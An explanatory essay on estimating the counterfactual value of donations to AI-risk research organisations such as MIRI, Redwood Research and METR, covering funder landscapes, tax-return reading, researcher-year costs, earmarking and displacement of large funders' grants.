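# The counterfactual value of donations to AI-risk research organisations

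## What the counterfactual value of a donation means

The counterfactual value of a donation is the outcome with the donation minus the outcome that would have occurred without it. The second outcome never happens, so it has to be estimated. This is true for any charity, but the estimate is especially difficult for organisations that research the risks of artificial intelligence, because a few very large funders supply most of their money and because a lower chance of catastrophe produces nothing that can be counted.

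Much of this research concerns existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, observed that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. The broader term is still used because some of the feared outcomes would leave people alive but with no say in what happens next.

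### The organisations and their funders

A typical AI-risk research organisation is a nonprofit whose staff study how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and what might prevent it. Redwood Research works on AI control, methods for getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to misbehave. Epoch AI collects data on how fast AI is advancing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on mathematical theory and now puts much of its effort into governance and public communication. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, also employ safety researchers, but investors and customers pay for their work.

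The case for leaving some of this work to donors is familiar in economics. A company that advances AI collects the reward quickly, while the risks are distant, uncertain and borne mostly by other people. Competing companies therefore spend too little on safety, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), which has supported the field since 2015 and is its largest philanthropic funder.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Individual grants have also grown, and now include $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch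 AI.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by a small grantmaking platform, gives best guesses for the other funders. Its estimates for 2026 include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Another $64 million is expected from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has long given. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, with some double counting, and more than half of that is from Coefficient Giving.

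Several of these organisations have changed their names, and older documents use the old ones. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) until January 2013. Singularity University had just bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two agreed on a new name for the institute to prevent confusion (MIRI, 2013). The institute had also passed its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and now planned to do only research. Its accounts from before 2013 therefore cover a conference and a training programme as well as research.

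Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Polaris Ventures, a smaller funder, is now called Macroscopic. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individual researchers, closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

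### Average, marginal and counterfactual value

*EA Concept*, an introductory page from the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), distinguishes average value from marginal value. It uses economists' old puzzle of why water, which everyone needs, costs less than diamonds, which nobody needs. The average value of water is enormous because people die without it, but its marginal value, the value of the next gallon, is tiny in a house with a working tap.

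Suppose a household's tap fails and a neighbour brings over a gallon of water, which is worth a great deal to the household. Suppose also that a second neighbour had already set out with an identical gallon, but saw the first one arrive and went home. The household is then exactly as well off as it would have been without the first neighbour's gift. The gift's only effect is that the second neighbour still has a gallon, so its counterfactual value depends on what the second neighbour does with that water.

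Donors often credit themselves with a share of an organisation's work equal to their share of its budget, which can overstate the difference they made. MIRI (2025) gave a median projection of $8 million for its 2026 spending, so someone who gave $100,000 could take credit for 1.25% of that year's work. But MIRI also expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve even if it raised nothing more, so nearly all of the 2026 work would have gone ahead without that donor. The gift could still have made an extra hire possible or let the staff plan further ahead, and the donor should ask whether it had effects like these.

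The fundraiser that followed shows how hard it can be to work out a donation's counterfactual value. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave roughly $1.8 million, of which the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million. That left MIRI short of its $6 million target, and its staff expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January a single donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. That gift was valuable partly because it let staff return to their work instead of raising money. The effect of a $10,000 donation in December is less clear, because it depends on what the January donor intended, which only that donor knows. If they meant to fill whatever gap remained, a smaller December total would have meant a larger January gift, and the $10,000 in effect saved the January donor that amount.

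Counterfactual value can also be negative. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the person's spine. The paramedics would have managed a full recovery, so although the bystander saved the patient's life, the patient ended up worse off than if the bystander had stood back.

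The same article applies the point to fundraisers. Total charitable giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so £1,000 that one charity raises would probably have reached another charity eventually. This doesn't strictly follow, because the national total could stay steady even if a particular donor would otherwise have spent the money on a holiday. Still, the right question is where the money would otherwise have gone.

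*The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (2025), by Princeton economist Seema Jayachandran for the Center for Global Development, compares two ways of raising money. One nonprofit beats three qualified rivals to a $2 million government contract. Another persuades a rich person to give $1 million that would otherwise have gone towards a bigger yacht. If the contract winner does *e* units of good per dollar and the best losing bidder would have done *p*, winning the contract adds 2(*e* − *p*) million units. The donation adds *e* million if it does the same good per dollar as the contract winner. The contract therefore adds more only if *e* is more than twice *p*, which Jayachandran considers possible but a high bar.

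A donor choosing between two AI-risk organisations is in much the same position as that government agency. If the money would have gone to a similar organisation anyway, the gift adds only the difference in value between the two. The calculation below compares giving the money with keeping it for private use, so this donor has to do it once for each organisation and subtract one result from the other.

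### From a gift to added research

The chain from a gift to new research fits in one line:

**added researcher-years = (D × n × u ÷ c) × a**

A researcher-year is one person's full-time research for a year. Its cost includes salary, overhead and computing. Every number in the table is invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | Researcher-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|
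| D | the gift | $100,000 | |
| c | the cost of a researcher-year | $250,000 | 0.4 |
| n | the share of the gift that other donors would not have supplied anyway | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| u | the usefulness of marginal spending relative to average spending | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| a | the share of the funded time that would not otherwise have gone to comparable research | 0.6 | 0.09 |

At the organisation's budgeted $250,000 per researcher-year, the gift buys 0.4 researcher-years, or nearly five months of one person's work. Its counterfactual effect is 0.09 researcher-years, a little under five weeks. The donor therefore pays about $1.1 million for each researcher-year that would not otherwise have existed. The three discounts in the table are each moderate, but multiplied together they remove more than three quarters of the apparent effect.

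The first step, D ÷ c, is the average that most donors calculate. The factor u converts this average to a marginal estimate, because an organisation that has already filled its best posts may get less from the next dollar. The factors n and a make the estimate counterfactual by excluding money that others would have given and research that the same people, or others like them, would have done anyway.

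Budolfson and Spears use a similar product in a 2019 chapter on the marginal effect of donations. They multiply three terms: the good done per unit of a charity's activity, the activity per dollar of its budget, and the change in its budget per dollar that the donor gives. Charity rankings tend to focus on the first two. If the third is zero, because someone else gives less to compensate, the donation does nothing, even at the best charity. Budolfson and Spears call this a "hidden zero", and they accept that a term may also be negative, so that the donation does harm. In the formula above, n is the term most likely to be a hidden zero.

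The result is also very sensitive to n, u and a. If the gift and the cost of a researcher-year stay the same, but n ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, u from 0.5 to 1, and a from 0.3 to 0.9, the result ranges from 0.006 to 0.324 researcher-years, a factor of 54. These ranges are invented too, though a reasonable person could believe a value at either end of each. The extremes are more likely than if the factors were independent, because some of them tend to move together. For instance, when money is plentiful, other donors are readier to fill a gap and the organisation has probably funded its best ideas already, so n and u both fall.

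Since organisations don't hire 0.09 of a person, a figure of 0.09 researcher-years is usually treated as an average over possible outcomes. It could mean a 9% chance of adding a full year of research and a 91% chance of adding none. *What is the marginal impact of a small donation*, a question on a forum for effective altruists, asks what $5 can do for a fund whose grants all start at $5,000. One answer is that the $5 will almost certainly change nothing but has a small chance of causing a whole extra grant, so the donor should multiply that chance by the size of the grant's effect.

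This works only if the donor knows roughly where the tipping points are and what happens beyond them. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for usually assuming that the next dollar will do about as much as the last one did. Their counterexample is a farmer with a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who judged by that result would never hire a second. Similarly, a research team may need several specialists before it can produce anything, in which case its past output is a poor guide to u.

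Côté and Steuwer point to the Shapley value as a better measure in principle. It averages each person's contribution over every order in which the people could have arrived, so it gives the two lifters half the credit each. Côté and Steuwer concede that calculating it takes far more information than anyone has about aid charities, and the same must be true of AI-risk research. The Shapley value is a sensible way to share credit for a joint achievement, but a donor deciding whether to give still needs to know what will happen if they don't.

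Research time is only a means of reducing risk, so a donation's value also depends on how much each added researcher-year lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. Estimates of this reduction differ far more than estimates of salaries or budgets.

All of these quantities also depend on the state of the economy, so an estimate of what $100,000 adds should state its date. Much of the expected funding depends on the share prices of AI companies, so a boom could lower n by leaving other donors with more to give. It could also raise c by pushing up salaries, and it could change what researchers would do if no donor paid them. A crash could reverse some of these changes but not others.

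## What AI-risk research organisations spend donations on

A donor needs an organisation's accounts to estimate *c*, the cost of a researcher-year, realistically. For a US nonprofit, the most detailed public source is usually Form 990, its annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Organisations must file the full form if they have gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000, according to the IRS's *Form 990-EZ* (2024), the shorter version for smaller organisations.

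### How to read a Form 990

MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) covers the 2024 calendar year, and its first page shows figures for two years side by side. These are the form's main lines.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions and grants received | $1.20M | $0.60M |
| Investment income | $0.65M | $0.89M |
| Other revenue | $0.01M | $0.04M |
| **Total revenue** | $1.86M | $1.53M |
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $4.76M | $4.90M |
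| Grants to others | $0.32M | $0.28M |
| Other expenses | $1.80M | $1.33M |
| **Total expenses** | $6.88M | $6.51M |
| **Net assets at year end** | $19.66M | $15.24M |

A single year's revenue can be a misleading guide to an organisation's finances. MIRI took in $1.5 million in 2024 and spent $6.5 million because it was still spending large gifts received in 2020 and 2021, as MIRI (2024) explained in a year-end update. Its yearly expenses had stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023, although it had held no formal fundraiser after 2019.

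Redwood Research is a more extreme case. It received $13.9 million in 2021 and spent $2.3 million, then received $22,060 in 2024 and spent $2.9 million, according to *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of tax returns. A donor who looked at either year alone would badly misjudge how much money Redwood needed.

The usual measure of reserves is net assets, which are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. MIRI's net assets of $15.2 million would have covered about 2.3 years of spending at the 2024 rate, a little more than the two years that MIRI aims to hold. But MIRI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that donors had restricted $6.3 million of this, nearly all of it by limiting when MIRI could use the money. The rest would have covered less than 17 months.

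In 2024, MIRI attributed $3.2 million of its spending to research and $1.8 million to outreach. The remaining $1.5 million went on management and fundraising, usually called overhead. These figures are approximate because managers estimate how each employee's time is divided among programmes.

The form also lists the pay of officers and the best-paid staff, and the number of employees. MIRI's count of 28 for 2024 includes anyone on the payroll at any point in the year and excludes contractors, so it isn't a count of full-time posts.

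A project without its own legal status can receive donations through a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit, and the money then appears on the sponsor's tax return. Before 2024, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative sponsored MATS, which trains new AI-safety researchers, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, had a different sponsor for most of 2022, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. Someone who searches for tax returns under either name in those years will therefore find little or nothing.

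Other gaps come from the accounting rules. The form leaves out gains on unsold investments, and MIRI had $558,102 of these in 2024. This is the main reason its audited accounts show revenue of $2.1 million for that year, rather than the $1.5 million on the form.

The form is also out of date by the time the public can read it. MIRI signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025. Within a few months, Dustin Moskovitz had given it $10 million, and MIRI reported that this and other gifts that winter roughly tripled its reserves. Even a recent return wouldn't show whether the research was good or would have happened anyway.

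### The Singularity Institute's returns for 2002 to 2009

*SIAI—An Examination* (2011) was the first detailed public reading of an AI-risk organisation's tax returns. In it, Brandon Reinhart, an outsider, went through eight years of filings by the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Reinhart had never given to the institute, but had pledged beforehand to pay for someone to attend one of its training camps. Contrary to Reinhart's expectations, the institute was not losing money, its conference did not run at a loss, and it did not depend on many small gifts.

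A few large donors supplied most of the money, and donations rose sharply from 2006, when these donors arrived. Three of them gave $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's donations: the investor Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). In an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart warned that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut its services, and hoped that its operating capacity would outgrow any one donor's annual gift. For a small donor, this reliance on large donors raises the question of how they would have responded to a shortfall.

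Officer pay jumped in 2006 and then fell steadily, even as donations grew. Reinhart took this as a sign of careful management. The figures were easy to get wrong, however. From 2002 to 2004 the returns listed payments to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main researcher, for work on AI as "grants". The 2009 return listed $95,550 for Yudkowsky's pay and, in the section on programmes, $83,934 for his writing, and Reinhart at first counted some of this money twice. Yudkowsky pointed out the mistake in the comments and added that even $95,550 was too high, because the payroll company had included his January 2010 salary in 2009.

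Reinhart also found that the institute's opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 lower than the previous year's figures implied. The gap nearly matched $72,000 of programme costs that the institute seemed to have left out of its 2005 totals. Reinhart concluded that no money was missing, which seems right, but the discrepancy shows that a small charity's return can contain errors as large as a year's salary.

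The institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, was free to attend until 2008, when the institute began charging fees and taking sponsorship. By 2010 it produced a surplus, but part of its cost was staff time. The institute had earlier estimated that the Summit made money only if its president's time was not counted, and roughly broke even otherwise. Donors were therefore probably not subsidising the conference by much, but they may have been paying for time the president could have spent on other work.

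The 2009 return reported a theft of $118,803. The suspect was a contractor, and the institute pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others. Board members gained online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions monthly. Reinhart listed the loss as a line in the accounts, but several commenters thought it deserved more attention. One argued that even a single failure of internal controls is evidence that others may follow. That seems fair, although the new checks were also evidence that the risk had fallen.

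The institute's reserves were also small. It had run a surplus in every year except 2008, when it spent part of its 2007 savings, but its assets would not have covered a full year of spending at the current rate. Reinhart advised it to save a year's expenses. The drawback for donors is that a gift held in reserve buys no research until the organisation spends it. The advice was probably still right for an institute of that size, since losing one donor could have meant losing staff.

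Research time cost far less than it does now. The institute put the cost of its 2009 summer fellows programme at about $30,000, including stipends for its own staff, for 15 people who stayed for varying periods over three months, or about $2,000 a person. It estimated that another $1,000 would buy nearly a month of such a fellow's time, which comes to roughly $12,000 a year. At that price, the stolen money could have paid for more than nine years of junior research. The estimate covers people who would accept very little for a summer, so it does not show what it would cost to keep an experienced researcher.

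Reinhart called the institute's use of money "highly efficient" and decided to donate. The tax returns support only the narrower finding that the institute spent most of its money on activities and didn't overpay its officers. Reinhart acknowledged the limits of tax documents and suggested asking what the institute would do with new funds. GiveWell asked it that question in a conversation the same year.

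### What organisations spend now

The table gives recent figures for four organisations. MIRI's figures come from its audited accounts, and those for Redwood and MATS come from Siviq, a website that presents tax returns in readable form. METR tests the most capable AI agents and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Its figures come from ProPublica's database page *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, except for its staff count, which comes from METR's own website. Percentages are shares of total spending, and a dash means there is no separate figure.

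| Organisation | Total spending | Staff | People | Computing | Offices | Training and advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7.66M (2025) | 28 on payroll at some point (2024) | 59% (2025) | – | 6% (2025) | 50% on outreach (2025) |
| Redwood Research | $2.92M (2024) | 6 on payroll at some point (2024) | 29%, without contractors (2024) | at least 21% (2024) | under 1% listed as occupancy (2024) | – |
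| METR | $8.23M (2024) | 25 technical and 7 operations, besides leadership and policy (2026) | at least 50% (2024) | partly donated | – | – |
| MATS | $2.93M (2024) | – | – | partly donated | – | training is its main activity |

The shares for outreach and people overlap, because MIRI's outreach programme includes the salaries of its communications staff.

MIRI's research spending fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while its outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Advertising alone went from $250 to $350,309. On average, MIRI spent 23 cents of each dollar in 2025 on research and about 50 cents on outreach. Donors who think public communication is the better way to reduce the risk may welcome this, but they shouldn't count their gifts as researcher-years.

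MIRI also spent more in 2025 than it had forecast. At the end of 2024, it expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million, and a year later it estimated about $7.1 million, but the audited total was nearly $7.7 million. An error of this size is ordinary for a small organisation that is hiring, so a donor should treat next year's budget as a rough estimate.

Redwood's spending fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024. Several technical staff had left during 2023, and Redwood had separated from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that it used to run. The 2024 total includes $679,955 in money and building improvements that Redwood transferred to the new Constellation organisation. Any calculation of Redwood's cost per researcher should exclude this amount, because none of it paid for research at Redwood.

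The METR and MATS figures are already badly out of date. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than eight times what it spent in 2024. Siviq reports that MATS had revenue of $6.3 million in 2024. The cash gifts MATS lists for 2025 total about $20.9 million, of which about 96% came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Both organisations have probably grown enough that the proportions of their spending have changed too.

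FAR.AI had more than 30 staff when it advertised for a *Finance Analyst*. It does paid consulting for AI companies but limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its revenue to protect its independence. Donations to an organisation with such a rule pay for research time and also let it turn down money that might compromise its findings.

### The cost of a researcher-year

A researcher costs much more than a salary, and MIRI's 2025 accounts make it possible to work out how much more. For every $100 of salary in its research programme, MIRI also spent:

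- $18 on benefits and payroll taxes
- $18 on contractors
- about $1 on travel, conferences and supplies
- $52 on management and fundraising, if research bears these costs in proportion to its share of programme spending

The full cost is therefore about $189 for each $100 of salary. MIRI's 2024 salaries averaged $154,000 per person on its payroll, so a researcher-year cost roughly $290,000. This estimate may be too low, because some of those people worked for only part of the year and researchers may earn more than the average employee. It could also be too high, because some of the contractors probably did research, in which case their fees bought extra research time.

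Redwood's figure is higher. After the transfer to Constellation, it spent $2.24 million in 2024, or $374,000 for each of its six employees. The count of six is misleading, though, because nearly all the salary money went to three people, one of whom left in July, so the others can only have worked there briefly. Redwood also paid contractors, including $105,000 to one person for managing research.

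A better method is to compare all spending with all pay. Redwood paid $742,000 to employees and $337,000 to contractors for general services, a total of $1.08 million. For each dollar of pay, Redwood spent $1.08 on other costs, more than half of which went to computing. The technical employee who left in July had received $145,529, an annual rate of about $250,000. At Redwood's ratio of spending to pay, a full year of that person's work would cost about $520,000.

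Both results are averages, but one more researcher at MIRI would not need another finance officer or head office. Excluding the share of management and fundraising lowers the cost from $290,000 to about $210,000, which is closer to the marginal cost of a hire when the organisation has spare desks and managers. If a donor uses this lower figure for *c* and also raises *u*, the usefulness of marginal spending, on the grounds that fixed costs don't grow, they count the same saving twice.

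Pay also depends on the wider job market. Elizabeth Barnes wrote in her *Quick takes* that fundraising partly limits METR's recruiting, since it has to hire people who could otherwise work at frontier labs. Averages from 2024 may therefore understate what the next good hire would cost today.

### Computing and paid AI use

Computing costs are easy to overlook in a tax return because the standard form has no line for them. Redwood's $623,121 is visible only because organisations must list their best-paid contractors on the form, and three of Redwood's top four were technology companies. Siviq's copy of the return lists $297,902 to DigitalOcean and $175,201 to Lambda for computing, and $150,018 to OpenAI for access to its models. Most of this money probably falls under "office expenses" and "information technology" in the main list of expenses. An organisation that spread the same amount over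 ten smaller suppliers might show no computing costs.

AI companies also provide some computing for free. MATS lists computing credits including $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but says it uses "significant free tokens", the units in which companies measure and sell AI use. Donations therefore don't cover the full cost of a researcher-year at METR. If the companies ended the free access, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer experiments.

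These costs are likely to grow because researchers increasingly use AI in their work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than the full cost of a researcher-year at Redwood in 2024. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. A nonprofit might also use less AI, especially for policy writing, and could choose cheaper models. But a donor-funded team that used AI as OpenAI does would face a very large bill. According to Epoch AI's *Support Us*, Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for computing in July 2026, which would cover one researcher's AI use for a year at OpenAI's median rate.

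If a MIRI researcher, who costs $290,000 a year, used AI at that rate and at list prices, the annual cost would rise to $890,000. A gift of $100,000 would then buy 0.11 researcher-years instead of 0.34, before any of the counterfactual discounts. The gift would still buy about as much research as before if AI tripled the researcher's output, and more if output rose further. A researcher-year in 2026 may contain far more work than one in 2024, so comparing the two could mislead donors.

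### Why a low overhead ratio says little about value

The overhead ratio is the share of spending that goes to management and fundraising. MIRI's was 27% in 2025, and Redwood's was 9% in 2024. Much of the difference comes from accounting, so it is weak evidence that Redwood turns more of each gift into research.

MIRI recorded almost all of its $483,000 in rent as a management cost, although its researchers and communications staff presumably use the office too. If it had divided the rent in proportion to salaries, its ratio would have been 22%. Redwood's ratio looks lower than it should because the transfer to Constellation counts as programme spending. Without the transfer, Redwood's ratio would have been 12%.

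Financial ratios can also be meaningless when revenue comes in bursts. Siviq calculates that the pay of Redwood's top officer was 1,462% of the organisation's revenue in 2024, and places Redwood in the bottom percentile for net margin, but Redwood was spending money it had received earlier.

Even a perfectly measured overhead ratio would matter less than donors tend to think. If *h* is the share of spending that goes to overhead and *v* is the value of each dollar spent on programmes, the average value of a donated dollar is (1 − *h*) × *v*. Cutting overhead from 27% to 10% raises this by 23%, whereas the choice of research project could easily change *v* by a factor of ten. If a project does harm, *v* is negative, and cutting overhead increases the harm because more of each dollar goes to the project.

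Some overhead also protects the rest of the budget. A part-time bookkeeper who checked the Singularity Institute's bank statements in 2009 would have raised its overhead ratio but might have saved it more than $100,000. Choosing a location for its low rent can also lose an organisation more money than it saves. Reinhart suggested that the institute move somewhere cheaper than the San Francisco Bay Area, and a commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* agreed, noting that most of the institute's work was writing. Another replied that the donors and potential staff were in the Bay Area, and that the Wikimedia Foundation had begun to receive multimillion-dollar gifts within a year or two of moving there from Florida. This one example proves little, since Wikipedia was growing anyway, but the argument for paying higher rent is reasonable.

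### What an earmarked gift does to a budget

Donors who dislike part of an organisation's work often earmark their gift, requiring the organisation to spend it on a particular project. The organisation can fully comply without spending any more on that project than it otherwise would have.

Suppose an organisation plans to spend $400,000 of unrestricted money on testing AI models and $600,000 on public advocacy. A donor then gives $100,000 for testing only. The organisation can pay for the first $100,000 of testing with the gift and move the same amount of its own money to advocacy. Testing stays at $400,000 and advocacy rises to $700,000. The donor's receipt is accurate, but the gift has paid for advocacy. (All of these numbers are invented.)

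The earmark guarantees extra spending on the project only if the gift exceeds what the organisation would have spent on it anyway. If the organisation planned to spend $400,000 on testing and receives an earmarked gift of $500,000, it has to spend at least $100,000 more on testing than it planned. The other $400,000 frees up money for advocacy or anything else. If *E* is the earmarked gift and *P* is the planned spending from movable funds, the project is guaranteed to grow by only *E* − *P*, or by nothing if *P* is larger. An organisation may choose to expand the project further, out of respect for the donor or because it agrees that the project matters.

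The Singularity Institute used to accept gifts earmarked for projects that it considered worthwhile. Those were the projects it was most likely to support from its general funds anyway, so a donor whose views were close to the institute's would have gained little by earmarking a gift.

Earmarks affect an organisation's spending more when it has little unrestricted money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes, expected to spend about $915,000 on projects about invertebrates through the end of 2026, all of it from gifts designated for invertebrate welfare. It had very little unrestricted money, so it could have moved little out of these projects when the gifts arrived. The restriction therefore probably determined what the organisation worked on.

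Epoch AI's case is less clear. Besides the $600,000 for computing, it lists $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, and $22.7 million in October for general support. The general grant could easily have covered either of the others. Whether the earlier grants changed Epoch AI's work depends on what it would have done between March and October without them. It might have delayed the tracker or built a smaller one, but it would very likely still have bought some computing time.

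A donor who wants a restriction to matter should ask how much the organisation would spend on the project without the gift, and whether it will commit to adding the gift to that amount. If it won't, the gift is close to unrestricted, and the donor should judge it by what the organisation would do with an extra unrestricted dollar.

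## Whether other donors would have paid instead

An unrestricted dollar adds nothing to an organisation's budget if another donor responds by giving a dollar less. Donors often call this displacement "funging". A small donor to AI safety should expect some of it, because one funder dominates the field. The gift's value then depends on what the other donor does with the money they saved.

### How one gift displaces another

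Suppose an organisation needs $2 million for next year, and a large foundation has decided to make sure that it gets $2 million. Other donors have given $400,000, so the foundation plans to give $1.6 million. Before it does, a small donor gives $100,000. The foundation now sees a gap of $1.5 million and fills it. It spends the $100,000 it has saved on its next-best grant, which goes to a different organisation. Suppose also that $100,000 does 10 units of good at the first organisation and 8 at the second. (All of these numbers are invented.)

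| | Without the small gift | With the small gift |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Small donor | – | $100,000 |
| Foundation | $1,600,000 | $1,500,000 |
| **The organisation's budget** | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| The foundation's next-best grant | – | $100,000 |
| **Good done** | 200 units | 208 units |

The organisation ends up in the same position as it would have been in without the gift, but the gift is still worth 8 units. A donor who ignored displacement would have estimated 10, which is much closer than the zero they might have estimated after hearing that the foundation would fill the gap anyway.

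The earlier estimate of 0.09 researcher-years for a $100,000 gift leaves out what other donors do with the $50,000 that they would otherwise have given. If they spend it on research that is 80% as productive, they add another 0.072 researcher-years, for a total of 0.162.

More generally, let *v* be the good that a dollar does at the organisation and *w* the good that it does in the large funder's next-best grant. Let *r* be the change in the large funder's giving to the organisation for each dollar that the small donor gives. A donated dollar is then worth

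**v + r × (v − w)**

With full displacement, *r* is −1 and the dollar is worth *w*. If the large funder doesn't react at all, *r* is 0 and the dollar is worth *v*. (The *n* of the earlier formula is 1 + *r*.)

In the example, *w* was nearly as high as *v*, but it could be much lower. The large funder may spend the saved money on a different cause. Coefficient Giving, for example, is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare this year. The small donor may also disagree with the funder about what is useful. Someone who gives to MIRI because they think most technical research is futile gains little if their gift frees Coefficient Giving to pay for more technical research. Displacement is much less of a concern for a donor who trusts the large funder's judgement.

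The money may also sit unspent for a while. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, even though it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and a typical grant now needs only one sign-off besides the investigator's. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for its AI teams, says most of the money that philanthropists hope to spend on AI safety is held up because very few people can find and check projects. If that is right, a saved $100,000 probably doesn't pay for another grant this year, and *w* is whatever a dollar can do later. The shortage also means that some good projects go unexamined, and a small donor who finds and funds one of them doesn't displace another donor.

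A gift to Redwood Research during its current two-year grant from Coefficient Giving is unlikely to reduce that grant. But it could reduce the next one, because the foundation will look at Redwood's reserves when it decides whether to renew.

### When a gift makes a large funder give more

A donation can also lead other donors to give more. Many organisations want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). A dollar from another donor can therefore allow an organisation to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner.

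Suppose an organisation accepts no more than half its budget from the foundation, and other donors have given $600,000. The foundation can then give at most $600,000. A new gift of $100,000 raises that limit to $700,000, so the budget grows by $200,000. The extra $200,000 does 20 units of good, but the foundation's share of it would otherwise have done 8 units elsewhere, so the gift is worth 12 units. In the formula, *r* is 1.

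The same foundation can behave in both ways. If that organisation needed only $1.1 million, the foundation would give $500,000, which is below its limit, and a new $100,000 gift would displace $100,000 of the foundation's money. A donor can find out which case applies by asking the organisation how much it is trying to raise and how much it will take from its largest funder.

Some grant processes make it easier to predict how other funders will respond to a donation. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, each evaluator estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to an applicant at every level of funding, and software turns these estimates into recommended grants. If the evaluators know that an applicant has already raised money elsewhere, they should value the next dollar less, and the software will recommend more for other applicants.

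Lightcone Commons is a new platform that uses the same process for several funders at once. Under its rules, funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Suppose Jaan Tallinn brings $10 million, another donor brings $100,000, and they agree on every project. The smaller donor will pay about 1% of each grant, including those at the top of the list, which Tallinn would have funded alone. The smaller donor's effect is therefore to add $100,000 for the projects at the bottom of the list, where Tallinn's money would have run out.

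### Who funds the field in 2026

The funding that a small gift displaces depends on which other funders are active and what they will pay for. Outside estimates of these funders' 2026 giving sometimes differ from the funders' own announcements.

| Funder | Outside estimate for 2026 | The funder's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | more than half of about $1.85 billion | on track for over $1 billion |
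| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | at least $1 billion in a year, across four programmes |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | $266 million for AI from 2018 to June 2026 |
| Macroscopic | up to $100 million | $100 million planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | $10–20 million planned for the main track; $34.3 million recommended in 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $6 million a year in the past | closed, with about $3.7 million left to distribute |

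The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the easiest to misread. Taylor (2026) explained in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the billion dollars covers life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes protecting children and preparing for biological threats as well as making AI models safer. The outside estimate of $250 million is a quarter of the total, as if the four programmes received equal shares, so spending on AI-risk research could be far lower. An organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models might also hesitate to take money from a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI.

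The estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund looks high. The fund announced $10 million to $20 million for the main track of its 2026 round, and smaller amounts for the other tracks. But its advance figures have been unreliable. The 2025 round came to $34.3 million, after the fund had estimated $10 million to $20 million.

Longview's estimate may be too low. Its running total for AI rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the estimate for the whole year. Most of this is its clients' money, so some of it may also appear under another funder's name.

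Large funders worry about displacement too. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, one of the first questions in every investigation is what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant. That is the right question, but two funders who both ask it can each wait for the other to pay, and the organisation may lose staff while they wait. A small donor who gives early can then be useful even if a large funder would eventually have paid.

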